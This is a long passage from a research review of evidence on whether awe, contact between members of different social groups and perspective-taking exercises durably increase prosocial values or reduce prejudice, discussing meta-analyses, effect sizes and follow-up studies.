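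Several studies suggest that feeling connected is at least as important as feeling small in explaining the link between awe and prosocial behaviour. Lin and colleagues combined correlations from many studies and estimated that feeling small accounted for 18% of the link and self-transcendence, a sense of being part of something beyond oneself, for 21%. More than half of the link involved neither. *Dispositional Awe Positively Predicts Prosocial Tendencies* looked at how prone people are to feel awe, and found that connectedness and empathy explained part of the link but feeling small explained none. *Awe Promotes Perspective-Taking via Self-Transcendence* (2025) found that awe made people more likely to consider another person's point of view, and that self-transcendence helped explain this beyond any effect of feeling small.

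If awe works by making people feel small, a film of empty galaxies should be as effective as any other. If it works by making them feel connected, the film may need to show people, and some of the apparent effect of awe may come from being reminded of other people.

### How long the effects last

Most awe experiments end within an hour. *Big Smile, Small Self* (Sturm, Datta and colleagues, 2022) reports an eight-week trial of "awe walks". The researchers randomly assigned 60 healthy older adults in California to one of two groups and asked everyone to take a 15-minute walk outdoors each week. They told one group to look for awe by tapping into their sense of wonder and going somewhere new if possible. The other group just walked. Participants photographed themselves on their walks and rated their emotions every day, including days without a walk.

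The analysis covered the 52 people who took at least two walks and completed the questionnaires before and after. The awe group felt more awe during their walks than the control group did, and they took up less space in their own photographs as the weeks passed. Outside the walks, their reported compassion and admiration grew relative to the control group's. These gains were small. Each awe walk was associated with a rise of 0.05 points on a seven-point scale of prosocial emotions, so eight walks would add about 0.4 points. The awe group's daily distress also fell more than the control group's, but they had started out somewhat more distressed, so part of that fall may have been a return to normal.

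The awe walks did not measurably change life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Although the awe group felt warmer towards others, they did not report helping others more than the control group did. The researchers estimated that the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, of 0.92 standard deviations, so it was too small to settle these points. The increase in daily compassion was measured while people were still taking the walks, so it can't show what would happen after they stopped.

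Sturm and colleagues could have partly answered that question. Participants filled in the questionnaires again three and six months after the walks ended, but the article doesn't report those results. It lists not testing whether the effects lasted among the study's limitations, and suggests that later differences in anxiety, depression or life satisfaction are unlikely because none had appeared by the end of the walks.

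Other follow-ups are shorter and concern well-being. *Developing a short form of the Awe Experience Scale* describes a study by Craig Anderson and colleagues, in which military veterans and young people from underserved communities who felt more awe had higher well-being and less stress a week later. Those who felt more awe may have differed in other ways from those who felt less, and the comparison doesn't show how either group treated others.

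No published experiment appears to have measured generosity, helping or value priorities more than a few weeks after an experience of awe, so the share of the initial effect that lasts is unknown. The evidence for lasting effects is weaker for awe than for the 30-minute benevolence exercise, which had a follow-up at four weeks, and much weaker than the evidence from Rokeach's surveys after more than a year.

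### Reminders of values people already hold

Four experiments with 1,440 people, presented at a 2025 conference on emotion, suggest a reason to expect the effects to fade. Earlier studies tested whether awe makes some values more important to people, while these experiments measured which values awe brings to mind. Compared with a control experience, awe reminded people more of universalism, stimulation, humility, achievement and hedonism, and less of conformity. The values that came to mind predicted how inspired people felt to act on them.

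Awe brought to mind both universalism and achievement, which are opposites in Schwartz's circle. A shift in priorities towards one should have weakened the other, so the mixture suggests that awe made people think of these values without changing how much they cared about them. A mountain view, for example, might make one climber think of humanity and another of the summit she has yet to reach. However, the experiments did not measure changes in the values' importance, so they don't rule out a small change in priorities.

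If awe mainly works as a reminder, its effect should fade as people's attention moves on, much as the settled dispositions model predicts. A reminder could still be useful at the right moment. For example, a charity might show a film of Earth from orbit just before asking for donations, and people who already care about strangers might give more. The film would probably have less effect on people who put little weight on universalism, since they would have less to be reminded of.

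### Whether stronger or repeated awe could do more

A few minutes of film may evoke much weaker awe than real experiences do, and Graziosi and colleagues suggest that their treatments may have been too subtle. The awe walks offer some support for repetition, since the awe people felt on their walks grew over the eight weeks, although one might expect it to fade as they got used to looking for wonder. But this result only concerns how people felt during the walks, and the same trial found no increase in helping.

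The case that profound awe can durably change people's values rests largely on astronauts' accounts. Many astronauts describe seeing Earth from space as a turning point that left them feeling connected to all of humanity and protective of the planet, and some say the change lasted. The writer Frank White named this the overview effect. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but astronauts are a small and highly selected group who have trained for years, and many spend the rest of their careers giving talks about what they saw. Those talks could sustain a change in outlook, as churches and political parties seem to sustain their members' habits. There is also no control group of astronauts who went to space without seeing Earth, so the effect of the view can't be separated from the effects of the rest of the trip.

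Virtual reality can give a similar view to people chosen at random. *The proximal experience of awe* (Nelson Coffey, 2019) describes one experiment with a virtual spacewalk and another with a video of Earth from space. Both increased awe, compassion, gratitude and love. But participants in both also heard the astronomer Carl Sagan read a passage from *Pale Blue Dot* that explicitly asks people to be kinder to one another. Sagan's words may have increased compassion as much as the view did.

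Graziosi and colleagues ran a virtual reality experiment without such a speech. One group of students floated up from the building they were sitting in until they could see the whole planet, a second made the same journey in reverse, and a third sat in a dull white living room. Both journeys produced more awe than the living room. Neither journey led students to pick up significantly more dropped pens, feel closer to other people or extend their moral concern more widely. With 91 students in three groups, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about half a standard deviation.

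A virtual reality headset may produce weaker awe than being in orbit does, in which case we can learn little from these results about what astronauts experience. But anyone who defends awe on these grounds gives up the inexpensive versions of the treatment, which are the ones that could reach millions of people. A fairer test of profound awe would be to offer places on a long wilderness expedition by lottery, then survey the winners and losers a year later about their values and how much they had given to strangers.

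## Contact between members of different groups

Research on intergroup contact, meaning personal interaction between members of different social groups, includes dozens of randomised experiments. Long follow-ups are more common in this research than in research on awe, where they are rare. Schools, armies and sports leagues already bring millions of people together, and many of these institutions could mix groups at little extra cost.

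The American psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954, when the United States was beginning to desegregate. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that white merchant seamen held more favourable racial attitudes the more voyages they had made with Black colleagues. Allport argued that contact reduces prejudice under favourable conditions. His student Thomas Pettigrew lists four:

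- The groups have equal status within the situation, whatever their status outside it.
- They share a goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

A football team with players from different groups can meet all four conditions, because teammates play by the same rules, want to win, depend on each other's passes and answer to a coach who put them together. Contact between a wealthy family and its cleaner does not meet the condition of equal status.

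Pettigrew also suggested four ways contact might work. People may learn that their beliefs about the other group were wrong, or bring their attitudes into line with their friendly behavior. They may also make friends in the other group, or start to question what their own group considers normal.

### How the estimated effect shrank

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), the most influential review of the evidence, combined 515 studies and found that contact was typically associated with less prejudice. It also reported that effects were larger in more rigorous studies and that publication bias did not seem to explain the result. However, few of the studies were randomised experiments, so many of the people with more contact may have been less prejudiced to begin with.

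Later reviews included only experiments. The table draws on *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) and *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026). Effects are in standard deviations.

| Review | Evidence combined | Average effect | Preregistered studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 studies, few of them experiments | 0.43 | – |
| Paluck, Green and Green, 2019 | 27 experiments with a delayed measurement | 0.39 | 0.02 (3 studies) |
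| Clochard, 2024 | 44 papers reporting experiments | 0.22 | 0.13 (13 studies) |
| Lowe, 2025 | 41 preregistered experiments | 0.08 for contact alone | 0.08 |
| Clochard, 2026 | 61 papers reporting in-person experiments | 0.29 | 0.15 |

With random assignment, the average effect fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39. But in every review that allows the comparison, preregistered experiments found much smaller effects than the rest.

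The last row breaks the downward trend, but fewer than 40% of Clochard's 61 papers were preregistered. He also found that suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. One correction for publication bias lowered his average from 0.29 to 0.24, and a deliberately conservative correction for selective analysis lowered it to 0.17. Both corrected averages were clearly above zero.

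The estimated effect also depends on which outcomes are counted. Lowe analyzed 13 of the studies in Clochard's 2024 review. The average effect in those 13 studies was 0.12 in Clochard's data, but 0.04 when Lowe counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as their main ones.

### What Lowe counted

Lowe's review is the best guide to what a new programme would achieve, because he started from researchers' registered plans instead of their publications. He searched three public registries and found 2,483 potentially relevant plans. Of these, 53 described an experiment that randomly assigned contact between existing groups and measured prejudice or relations between them. He obtained results for 41 of these experiments, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries.

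For each experiment, he then looked up the primary outcomes named in the plan and recorded the effect on each. On average, researchers had reported 92% of these outcomes, so they could have left out few disappointing results. He combined each experiment's effects into one figure and averaged across experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Publication bias usually makes small experiments appear to find larger effects than big ones, but he did not see that pattern here. The 12 experiments without results could still differ from the rest.

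The average of 0.08 is for contact alone, since most of the comparisons are between people in mixed groups and people who did the same activity within their own group. If half of a control group would accept a neighbour from the other group, an effect of this size would raise the share to 54%. Experiments that compared a whole programme, such as mixed job training, with no programme found a larger average effect of 0.13. This is close to Clochard's 0.15 for preregistered experiments, which also include whole programmes.

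The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren assigned some Christian and Muslim men to 16 weeks of vocational training in mixed classes, some to classes of their own religion and some to no training. Weeks later, men from the single-religion classes favoured their own group more in a money-sharing game than untrained men did. Mixed classes would therefore seem more effective when compared with single-religion classes than when compared with no training. But across the five experiments that allowed such a test, Lowe found no general sign that time with one's own group increases prejudice.

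Results also vary between places. Lowe models each observed effect as the true effect in that setting plus chance error, with the true effects varying around their average by a standard deviation of about 0.1. From this, he predicts that the effect in a new setting will most likely fall between −0.2 and 0.35, and that roughly three-quarters of future programmes will have an effect above zero. Researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 in a simple comparison, but the experiments in the review averaged fewer than 1,000 people in total.

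The review covers 41 treatments, which lasted from a few minutes on a doorstep to more than a thousand hours in a Norwegian army camp, with a median of one hour. In half of them, participants met only one member of the other group. None concerned race relations in the United States, the subject that first prompted the contact hypothesis.

### Better conditions, longer contact and online contact

Programmes that met Allport's four conditions were no more successful than others, contrary to what his theory predicts. Lowe found that the 14 in-person experiments that met all four had a slightly smaller average effect than the full set. Programmes lasting at least four hours did no better either. In-person experiments that were both long and well designed by Allport's standards had an average effect of about 0.05 standard deviations.

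These comparisons can't show that the conditions are useless, because the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, a researcher is more likely to run a long programme where relations are bad and progress is hard. Deciding whether an experiment meets a condition is also subjective. Clochard asked members of the public to read descriptions of the 61 in-person designs and judge how fully each met the conditions. The average score for each condition was between 60 and 69 out of 100. No design fully met any of the conditions, although almost all of the papers claimed to satisfy at least one.

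Experiments that vary one condition at random are more informative, and they tend to support Allport. In one of his own experiments, Lowe randomly assigned men in India to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams, and randomised their opponents too. Sharing a team with men of other castes improved behaviour towards them. Playing against them seemed to worsen it, though that estimate was imprecise. Cooperation within the team mattered less than one might expect, since mixed teams had similar benefits whether Lowe paid players for the team's performance or their own.

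Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers in a West Bengal factory either to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. On assembly-line tasks that required constant coordination, mixing lowered output but tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. On tasks that people could do more or less independently, it had neither effect. Employers might therefore avoid mixing teams in the jobs where it would improve attitudes most.

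Surprisingly, the seven online experiments in Lowe's review had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the in-person ones, even after he adjusted for the length of contact and the timing of the survey. Six of the seven brought together supporters of opposing political parties, and in six of the seven people communicated only by text. In one, Erin Rossiter and Taylor Carlson paired Americans with a supporter of the other party to discuss the 2020 election, while a control group wrote an essay about it alone. Three days later, the people who had talked were 0.36 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than the control group.

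Lowe offers three explanations for the stronger effects online. People may be less anxious when they type to a stranger than when they meet one. Online participants may pay closer attention to the task and the survey. Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, may also be stronger online. Separately, political hostility may be easier to reduce than ethnic or religious prejudice, although the one online experiment on religion also found a strong effect. Nobody has yet settled the question by randomly assigning people to meet online or in person.

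Seeing more of another group online does not appear to be enough to change attitudes. *Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025) reports that people with more contact across racial lines on social media were less prejudiced, both at one point in time and over time. But when the researchers changed the racial mix of accounts in participants' real Twitter feeds, they found no effect on attitudes or behaviour. A feed does not require anyone to reply, which may be why it had less effect than a conversation.

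### What remained months later

Averages across experiments provide little evidence about how long effects last. Clochard found no sign that effects were smaller in later measurements, but he warns that researchers may run a long follow-up only when the first result is encouraging. More than half of the 209 outcomes in his analysis were measured during the contact or immediately afterwards, and only 44 were measured more than a month later.

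After the war with Islamic State, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers in Iraq to all-Christian teams or to teams that also included Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, according to Lowe, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. Few brief treatments have produced a change in behaviour that large half a year later. But Mousa detected no effect on behaviour outside football, such as attending a mixed social event, visiting a restaurant in the mainly Muslim city of Mosul or donating to a charity serving both communities.

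The cricket experiment showed a similar pattern. When Lowe let the men choose teammates for a future match, those whose teammates had all been from other castes picked about 50% more players from other castes. They also traded and made friends with other-caste men who had not been on their team, but these effects were weaker and involved people from the same village.

In a much more intensive test, researchers randomly assigned Norwegian army recruits to rooms for eight weeks of basic training. Roommates had equal rank and worked on shared tasks, and officers enforced cooperation. Gordon Dahl and colleagues found that men who lived with women had more egalitarian views about gender at the end of training than men who did not, but the researchers detected no difference at a six-month follow-up. In a related experiment, recruits who shared rooms with members of ethnic minorities came to think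 better of immigrants' work ethic, but did not become more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

The results may differ between the two countries because continuing contact preserved the change in Iraq. The Iraqi players could keep training with the Muslims they had met, while the Norwegian men left their shared rooms. However, the studies also measured different outcomes. Mousa measured time spent with people from the programme, while the Norwegian men answered survey questions about women in general.

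The conditions of contact may affect how long a change lasts, even if they make no difference at first. In Mexico, Kenneth Greene and colleagues had supporters of opposing parties spend ten minutes online answering trivia questions and discussing whether people value friendship or professional success more. They told some pairs that both people's answers would count equally towards a reward, and others that only one person's would count. Both versions immediately made people treat the other side more tolerantly, but the effect lasted only for pairs with equal status.

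The mixed youth camps in West Bengal had the best results after a year. Ghosh, Lowe and colleagues randomly assigned 412 Hindu and Muslim boys to a control group or to a two-week camp with mixed teams. The camps improved an overall index of relations between the groups by 0.15 standard deviations for Hindus and 0.10 for Muslims. Boys who attended also made more friends of the other religion, and about 100% of that gain remained a year later.

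However, meeting more Muslims does not seem to explain the Hindu boys' improvement. Some camp teams were half Muslim and others one-fifth Muslim. Boys who had more teammates from the other religion were less willing to play with a stranger from that religion afterwards, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and this effect came mainly from the Hindu boys. The researchers found some evidence that lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation had helped, but little that singing and dancing together had. Every camp team was mixed, so they could not compare some contact with none, and the first few Muslim teammates may still have helped.

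Other programmes had smaller effects to begin with. In Afghanistan, Yang-Yang Zhou and Jason Lyall studied more than 300 hours of vocational training that locals and migrants attended together. They found no effect on locals' attitudes or behaviour towards migrants, either after the training or at least eight months later. *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* describes a meeting with LGBT people that reduced one form of prejudice immediately but not a week later. The researchers suggest that the meeting was too short for friendships to form.

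Effects might also take time to appear. *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact* evaluated the NCS, a large British youth programme, and found no direct improvement in relations between groups immediately afterwards. Another study of the programme found a small improvement in attitudes four to six months later. Friendships that began on the programme could have deepened in the meantime, but the two studies used different participants and methods, so comparing them can't show that the effect grew.

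### Why liking a teammate may not change views of the group

For contact to change a Christian footballer's values, his goodwill would have to spread at least from his Muslim teammates to Muslims in general. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that goodwill usually does spread this way. In their data, contact affected people's attitudes toward a whole group about as much as their attitudes toward the members they met, and it even affected their attitudes toward groups that weren't involved in the contact.

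The preregistered experiments are less encouraging. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiment, which kept the participants and treatment constant. Effects on attitudes or behaviour towards the whole group were between 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. Only a handful of experiments measured both, and the outcomes also differed in other ways. For example, a count of a participant's Muslim friends includes any he made during the programme, while a question about how he feels about Muslims does not.

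The effects of contact usually extend to the group as a whole, but they are small. Most of the outcomes behind Lowe's average effect of 0.08 concerned the whole group, and the average was about the same when he left out the others. Clochard also found a clearly positive effect on views of whole groups, only slightly smaller than the effect on views of the people met.

This has two possible explanations. People may treat a likeable acquaintance as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. A man who believes that Muslims are hostile can keep that belief by deciding that Ahmed is "not like the others". Alternatively, people may be reasoning well. Three friendly teammates are a tiny and unusual sample of a population of millions, so meeting them should not change a careful person's beliefs about the group much. Lowe suggests comparing how much people generalise with how much the evidence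 justifies.

If small samples are the problem, meeting more people should help. Lowe and colleagues tested this by having Hindus work with either the same Muslim for six days or a different Muslim each day. Working with one person did more to create friendships and economic ties. Only those who met several people changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement changed how people behaved towards Muslims they had not met. There may be a trade-off between contact that people want to continue and contact that teaches them about a group.

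Psychologists also disagree about whether to draw attention to group membership. Some argue that people should get to know each other as individuals, so that they stop thinking in terms of groups. Others argue that a Hindu who hardly thinks of his colleague as a Muslim has no reason to apply what he learns about him to other Muslims. They would remind people of the groups and choose members who seem typical of them. One experiment that prompted British football fans to think of the Egyptian player Mohamed Salah as a typical Muslim supports this view. But such reminders make the purpose of an experiment easier to guess, so they could increase demand effects as well as real generalisation. Many recent experiments avoid them for that reason.

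### The case from friendship and everyday life

Defenders of the contact hypothesis can reply that most experiments poorly reproduce the kind of contact they have in mind. An hour with an assigned partner is different from a friendship, which may take years to change someone. To study contact in ordinary life, researchers have surveyed the same people repeatedly.

The traditional analysis tests whether people who report more contact in one survey have warmer attitudes in the next, after adjusting for their initial warmth. Suppose Anna is open-minded and Ben is authoritarian, and in every survey Anna reports more foreign friends and warmer feelings than Ben. A single rating of warmth measures this stable difference imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference. Anna's larger number of foreign friends then helps to predict her later warmth even if those friends have not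 changed her.

A stricter method compares Anna with herself. It estimates her usual level of contact and her usual warmth, then asks whether an unusually sociable period is followed by unusually warm feelings:

change from usual warmth = β × previous change from usual warmth + γ × previous change from usual contact + chance

The effect of contact, γ, should be positive if contact changes people, and zero if people who have more contact were already different.

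Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence*, applied both methods to 31 datasets with 33,348 people. The traditional method gave a small but significant average effect of 0.05, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The stricter method gave 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.021. A third method, which adjusted for people's earlier answers as well as their most recent ones, also showed no significant effect. People who usually have more contact with other groups are usually warmer towards them, with a correlation of 0.31, but these data give little reason to think that ordinary contact made them warmer. The Twitter experiment also showed a correlation but no detectable effect.

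Friehs and colleagues do not conclude that contact is ineffective. Only about a quarter of their datasets were large enough to detect effects of the size usual in this field, though combining the datasets helps. They also point out that most of the surveys followed people whose social lives were fairly stable. Another conversation with a familiar neighbour may have no effect even if the first one did.

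*Towards a habit-rupture model of intergroup contact in everyday settings* (Paolini, Dixon and colleagues, 2026) describes everyday contact as a habit that people keep until a major disruption, or rupture, changes whom they meet. On this view, researchers should look for changes in attitudes when someone moves away or starts university, and expect little change in an ordinary year.

In *Contact Ruptures*, Meleady, Shulman and colleagues followed 429 British students starting university and 373 people on a year-long study-abroad programme. Contact with people of other nationalities rose sharply when participants moved and stayed higher across three later surveys. Students with larger increases in positive contact also became warmer towards other nationalities, and those with larger increases in negative contact became cooler. Warmer attitudes were associated with increases in intimate contact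 but not in casual contact.

This is the defenders' best current evidence that contact can matter over time, and it fits the idea that friendship is the kind of contact that matters. But Meleady and colleagues measured changes that happened together. A student may make foreign friends because she became more curious about the world in her first term. Other parts of university life, such as new ideas or distance from her parents, could also cause both changes.

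Random assignment can remove that doubt, and experiments with roommates come close to a randomised rupture. In South Africa, Lucia Corno and colleagues found that white students whose university assigned them a Black roommate became less prejudiced on a test of automatic associations. The Norwegian recruits' lives were disrupted at least as abruptly, but their changed views on gender had disappeared within six months. Under the rupture theory, this could be because leaving the army camp was a second rupture that ended the new habit. That is plausible, but it also means that the contact has to continue for the change to last.

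In *From exposure to contact*, Holubowska and Renninger (2026) analysed sixteen waves of a national survey in New Zealand with 76,253 respondents, using a method that removes stable differences between people. When a group's share of a neighbourhood rose, residents had more contact with that group, and more contact was associated with warmer feelings towards it. Living near more members of the group had almost no association with warmth once the analysis accounted for contact. This supports the idea that interaction matters more than proximity. However, people partly choose their neighbourhoods and acquaintances, and someone whose feelings have already warmed may seek more contact.

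Nikhil Sengupta and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2023 that New Zealanders whose positive contact with Māori increased did not become more supportive of Māori political causes. Political support may be harder to change than warmth, so both findings could be right. Sengupta has since run a 13-year test of whether contact changes individuals. APS's *Rethinking Intergroup Contact* (2025) lists it among the talks at a psychology convention, but he does not appear to have published the results, so the study can't yet support either side.

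If the defenders are right about friendship and ruptures, contact works by changing people's social lives. A year abroad can do that, but a single conversation could do it only if the two people stayed in touch.

### When a small effect is worth its cost

An effect of 0.05 or 0.08 standard deviations can still be worthwhile if it costs almost nothing. Schools have to seat their pupils anyway, so deciding who sits next to whom is nearly free. A two-week camp with the same effect would be much harder to justify. If a new seating plan improved the attitudes of a million pupils by 0.05 standard deviations, about 25,000 more of them would give the tolerant answer to a yes-or-no question that had divided them evenly.

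Felix Elwert and colleagues tested such a plan in Hungarian schools by randomising the seating of more than 2,000 pupils, which gave children several hundred hours beside a classmate from another ethnic group. They found no significant effect on discrimination or friendships between ethnic groups. But a simple comparison of two groups of 1,000 pupils has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.05. Lowe argues that even an effect that small would pass a cost-benefit test. A school could also keep the plan in place for years, so the benefit would not have to outlast the contact.

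The total effect may also be larger than the effect on participants, because people around them may change too. In Nigeria, a programme run with the aid organisation Mercy Corps brought farmers and herders together on committees that spent $27,000 on projects such as wells. After 18 months, attitudes and security had improved across the ten communities that took part compared with five that did not, even though most residents had not joined in. With only fifteen communities, the size of that benefit is very uncertain. In Lebanon, a survey of parents whose teenagers were in a mixed support programme found mostly no effect on the parents.

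A planner has to weigh these possible gains against the risk of doing harm. If three-quarters of programmes have a positive effect, the remaining quarter have none or make relations slightly worse. In the Lebanese programme, teenagers from mixed classes were less prejudiced two weeks later, but they were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The reluctance came from the Lebanese majority, not the Syrian refugees. In the Indian camps, too, the boys who reacted badly to additional contact were from the dominant group.

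A planner would also want to compare contact with other uses of the money, but Clochard found that none of the 61 papers he reviewed estimated the reduction in prejudice per dollar spent. Lowe doubts that other approaches would do much better under equally strict standards, although he found that a short, structured doorstep conversation reduced prejudice more than briefly meeting a canvasser from the group concerned. The case for contact is therefore strongest where an institution already brings people together and can mix them at no extra cost, provided that it tests the arrangement on a few thousand people first.

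## Exercises in imagining another person's life

Perspective-taking means deliberately imagining a situation as another person experiences it. People can do it alone in a few minutes by answering questions on a website, playing a text game or wearing a virtual reality headset, whereas contact between groups usually requires an institution to bring people together. Aid organisations already use perspective-taking exercises. The UN refugee agency, for example, has offered a game called "My Life as a Refugee".

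### What imagining adds to ordinary sympathy

In the classic experiment, participants listen to an interview with someone in distress. Beforehand, some read an instruction to "try to imagine how the person being interviewed feels about what has happened". Others read an instruction to "try to be as objective as possible" and avoid getting caught up in what the person has been through. Afterwards, participants rate how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they feel, and researchers average the ratings into a score for empathic concern. People who imagined the other person's feelings usually score higher.

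People who imagined another person's life showed more concern than people who stayed objective, but both groups were following instructions. As McCullough (2019) explains in *Empathy*, the comparison therefore can't show whether imagining raised concern above its usual level or staying objective lowered it. Finding out requires a third group with no instructions.

*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe et al., 2020) combined 177 results from 85 papers, some of which had such a group.

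| Comparison | Results | Difference in concern (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the other person's feelings, against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagining oneself in the same situation, against staying objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instructions, against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagining the other person's feelings, against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

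Most of the classic effect therefore seems to come from people suppressing sympathy they would otherwise have felt. In one preregistered experiment, people given no instructions already averaged 5.67 out of 7 for empathy, which left limited room for an exercise to raise it.

The small figure in the last row is also more reliable than the large one in the first. McAuliffe and colleagues estimated each difference with nine statistical methods, most of which correct for publication bias. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 for imagining compared with no instructions, and from 0.05 to 0.68 for imagining compared with staying objective.

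An exercise may still have more effect in everyday life than it did in these experiments. The participants, mostly university students, were already paying attention to one person's story. Someone scrolling through the news can skip the story, and an exercise might help by making them stop. On the other hand, imagining seemed to increase concern less when the victims were from another social group, and may even have reduced it. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect this result was a fluke, because it did not recur in the larger set of comparisons between imagining and staying objective.

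### From feeling to action

*Perspective taking can promote short-term inclusionary behavior toward Syrian refugees* (Adida, Lo and Platas, 2018) describes an experiment with 5,400 American adults just before the 2016 presidential election. One group imagined fleeing a war-torn country and wrote about what they would carry, where they would go and what would be hardest. Another group saw a graph showing how few Syrian refugees the United States had agreed to take compared with other rich democracies. A control group did neither, to provide a baseline for behaviour. Everyone could then write an anonymous letter in support of admitting Syrian refugees, which the researchers promised to send to the next president.

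Of the people who had imagined being refugees, 20.8% wrote a supportive letter, compared with 18.8% of the control group. The graph had no significant effect. Some people used the letter to oppose refugees, so the researchers sorted the letters by hand, which was sensible but not in their preregistered plan.

The exercise had little or no effect on attitudes. It made a clear difference to letter-writing only among people who gave refugees the highest rating, 7 out of 7. When people had the chance to write straight away, the share who did so rose from 23% to 34% among Democrats and from 4.6% to 7.4% among Republicans, although the researchers had not planned to compare the parties. Adida and colleagues conclude that the exercise probably nudged people who already supported refugees to act on their views. Such a nudge, like the reminders that awe may provide, does not change people's values.

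Virtual reality might have a stronger effect than a written exercise because people don't have to imagine the details themselves. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) used a 15-minute story in which "you" lose your job and your flat, sleep in your car until the police impound it, and ride a night bus for shelter. In the larger of its two experiments, 439 people either read this story and imagined living it, played it on a desktop computer, experienced it through a headset, or read a packet of facts about homelessness. They could then sign a petition for affordable housing, which would raise their taxes, and offer part of their payment to a homeless shelter.

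| Group | People | Empathy (1 to 7) | Signed the petition | Average donation (out of $10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about homelessness | 107 | 4.79 | 75% | $7.63 |
| Written story | 104 | 5.31 | 63% | $7.86 |
| Desktop version | 113 | 5.21 | 66% | $8.20 |
| Virtual reality | 115 | 5.16 | 85% | $8.00 |

The people who read the story reported the most empathy but signed the petition least often. Together, the three groups that imagined being homeless felt more empathy than the group that read facts, but they were no more likely to sign. Headset users signed more often than people who read the story or played it on a screen, as they had in the smaller experiment. They also signed more often than the group that read facts, but that difference was not statistically significant. The donation results are not very informative, because 70% of participants gave the maximum.

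### What remained weeks later

To test durability, Adida and colleagues asked a random half of their participants to answer the final questions roughly eight days after the exercise. By then, people who had imagined being refugees were no more likely to write a letter than the control group. The gap closed largely because the control group wrote more letters than it had the week before, perhaps because the election was approaching. The exercise may have brought forward a decision that some people would soon have made anyway.

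A Hungarian experiment had more encouraging follow-up results. *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye* (Simonovits, Kézdi and Kardos, 2017) tested an online text game about prejudice against Roma people. Players take the role of an eighteen-year-old Roma who grew up in orphanages and arrives in Budapest to live independently. They choose which flats to visit and toss coins to settle matters of luck, but landlords turn them away, passengers on the tram mutter about thieves, and a shopkeeper pretends the shop is closed.

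The researchers randomly assigned 292 young adults to play the game and 287 to a control group. Right after the game, the players were 0.26 standard deviations less prejudiced than the control group, adjusting for differences in background. A month later the difference was 0.16, about 60% of the initial difference. The later estimate has a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, so the effect could have disappeared entirely by then.

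Simonovits and colleagues argue that the effect may not have faded at all. Their first survey missed everyone who quit the game, while the second included some of those people, which diluted the average effect. They estimate that the effect after a month on people who had started playing was 0.25 standard deviations, about the same as the immediate effect. But the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.46, so the data are compatible with anything from near-total fading to no fading.

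Drop-out is a bigger worry, because 34% of the game group left before finishing the first survey, compared with 9% of the control group. Some players complained that the game was biased against non-Roma Hungarians, and people who felt that way may have been more likely to quit. Reassuringly, prejudice scores from an earlier survey did not predict who would leave. The control group also answered the prejudice questions before doing any task of their own, so the immediate result could partly be a demand effect. A demand effect is less likely to explain the result a month later.

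The researchers did not observe any behaviour towards Roma people, and the closest measure was how people said they would vote. At the follow-up, players were about 10 percentage points less likely than the control group to favour Jobbik, then Hungary's main far-right party. This estimate is remarkably large for a short text game, its margin of error is also about 10 points, and the researchers had not listed the question in their preregistered plan.

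The game's effect spread somewhat beyond its topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, players felt about 4 points warmer towards Roma people than the control group did, and about 6 points warmer towards refugees, whom the game didn't mention. They didn't feel significantly warmer towards homeless people. This looks more like greater warmth towards ethnic outsiders than a rise in universalism, which should also include concern for homeless people.

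The longest follow-up comes from the smaller virtual reality experiment, in which 117 people either experienced the story about homelessness through a headset or read it. Herrera and colleagues surveyed them again after two, four and eight weeks, and report that virtual reality led to more positive attitudes that lasted longer. The headset group's attitudes towards homeless people were more favourable than the readers' by roughly 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards, 0.45 after two weeks and 0.21 after eight. Each difference has a margin of error of about 0.36, so the eight-week difference alone is weak evidence.

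More importantly, the experiment had no untreated group and did not measure attitudes beforehand. Attitudes in both groups became less favourable over the eight weeks, and they declined faster among people who had read the story. The results can't show whether either version initially improved attitudes, so no one can calculate what share of any improvement lasted.

The difference in behaviour appeared mainly on the first day, when 82% of the headset group and 61% of the other group signed the petition. Two weeks later, the headset group used words such as "we" and "our" more often in letters to elected officials, but their letters were neither longer nor more emotional. At eight weeks, the two groups' letters to a friend did not differ significantly on any of the seven features the researchers analysed.

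Attitudes might improve after the emotion has passed, as people think over what they felt. In an older experiment by Daniel Batson's team, people who had imagined a convicted murderer's feelings had no better attitudes towards murderers than the comparison group straight afterwards, but had better attitudes one to two weeks later. As in the classic experiment, however, the comparison group had tried to stay objective, so some of the later difference could come from that group's practice at being detached.

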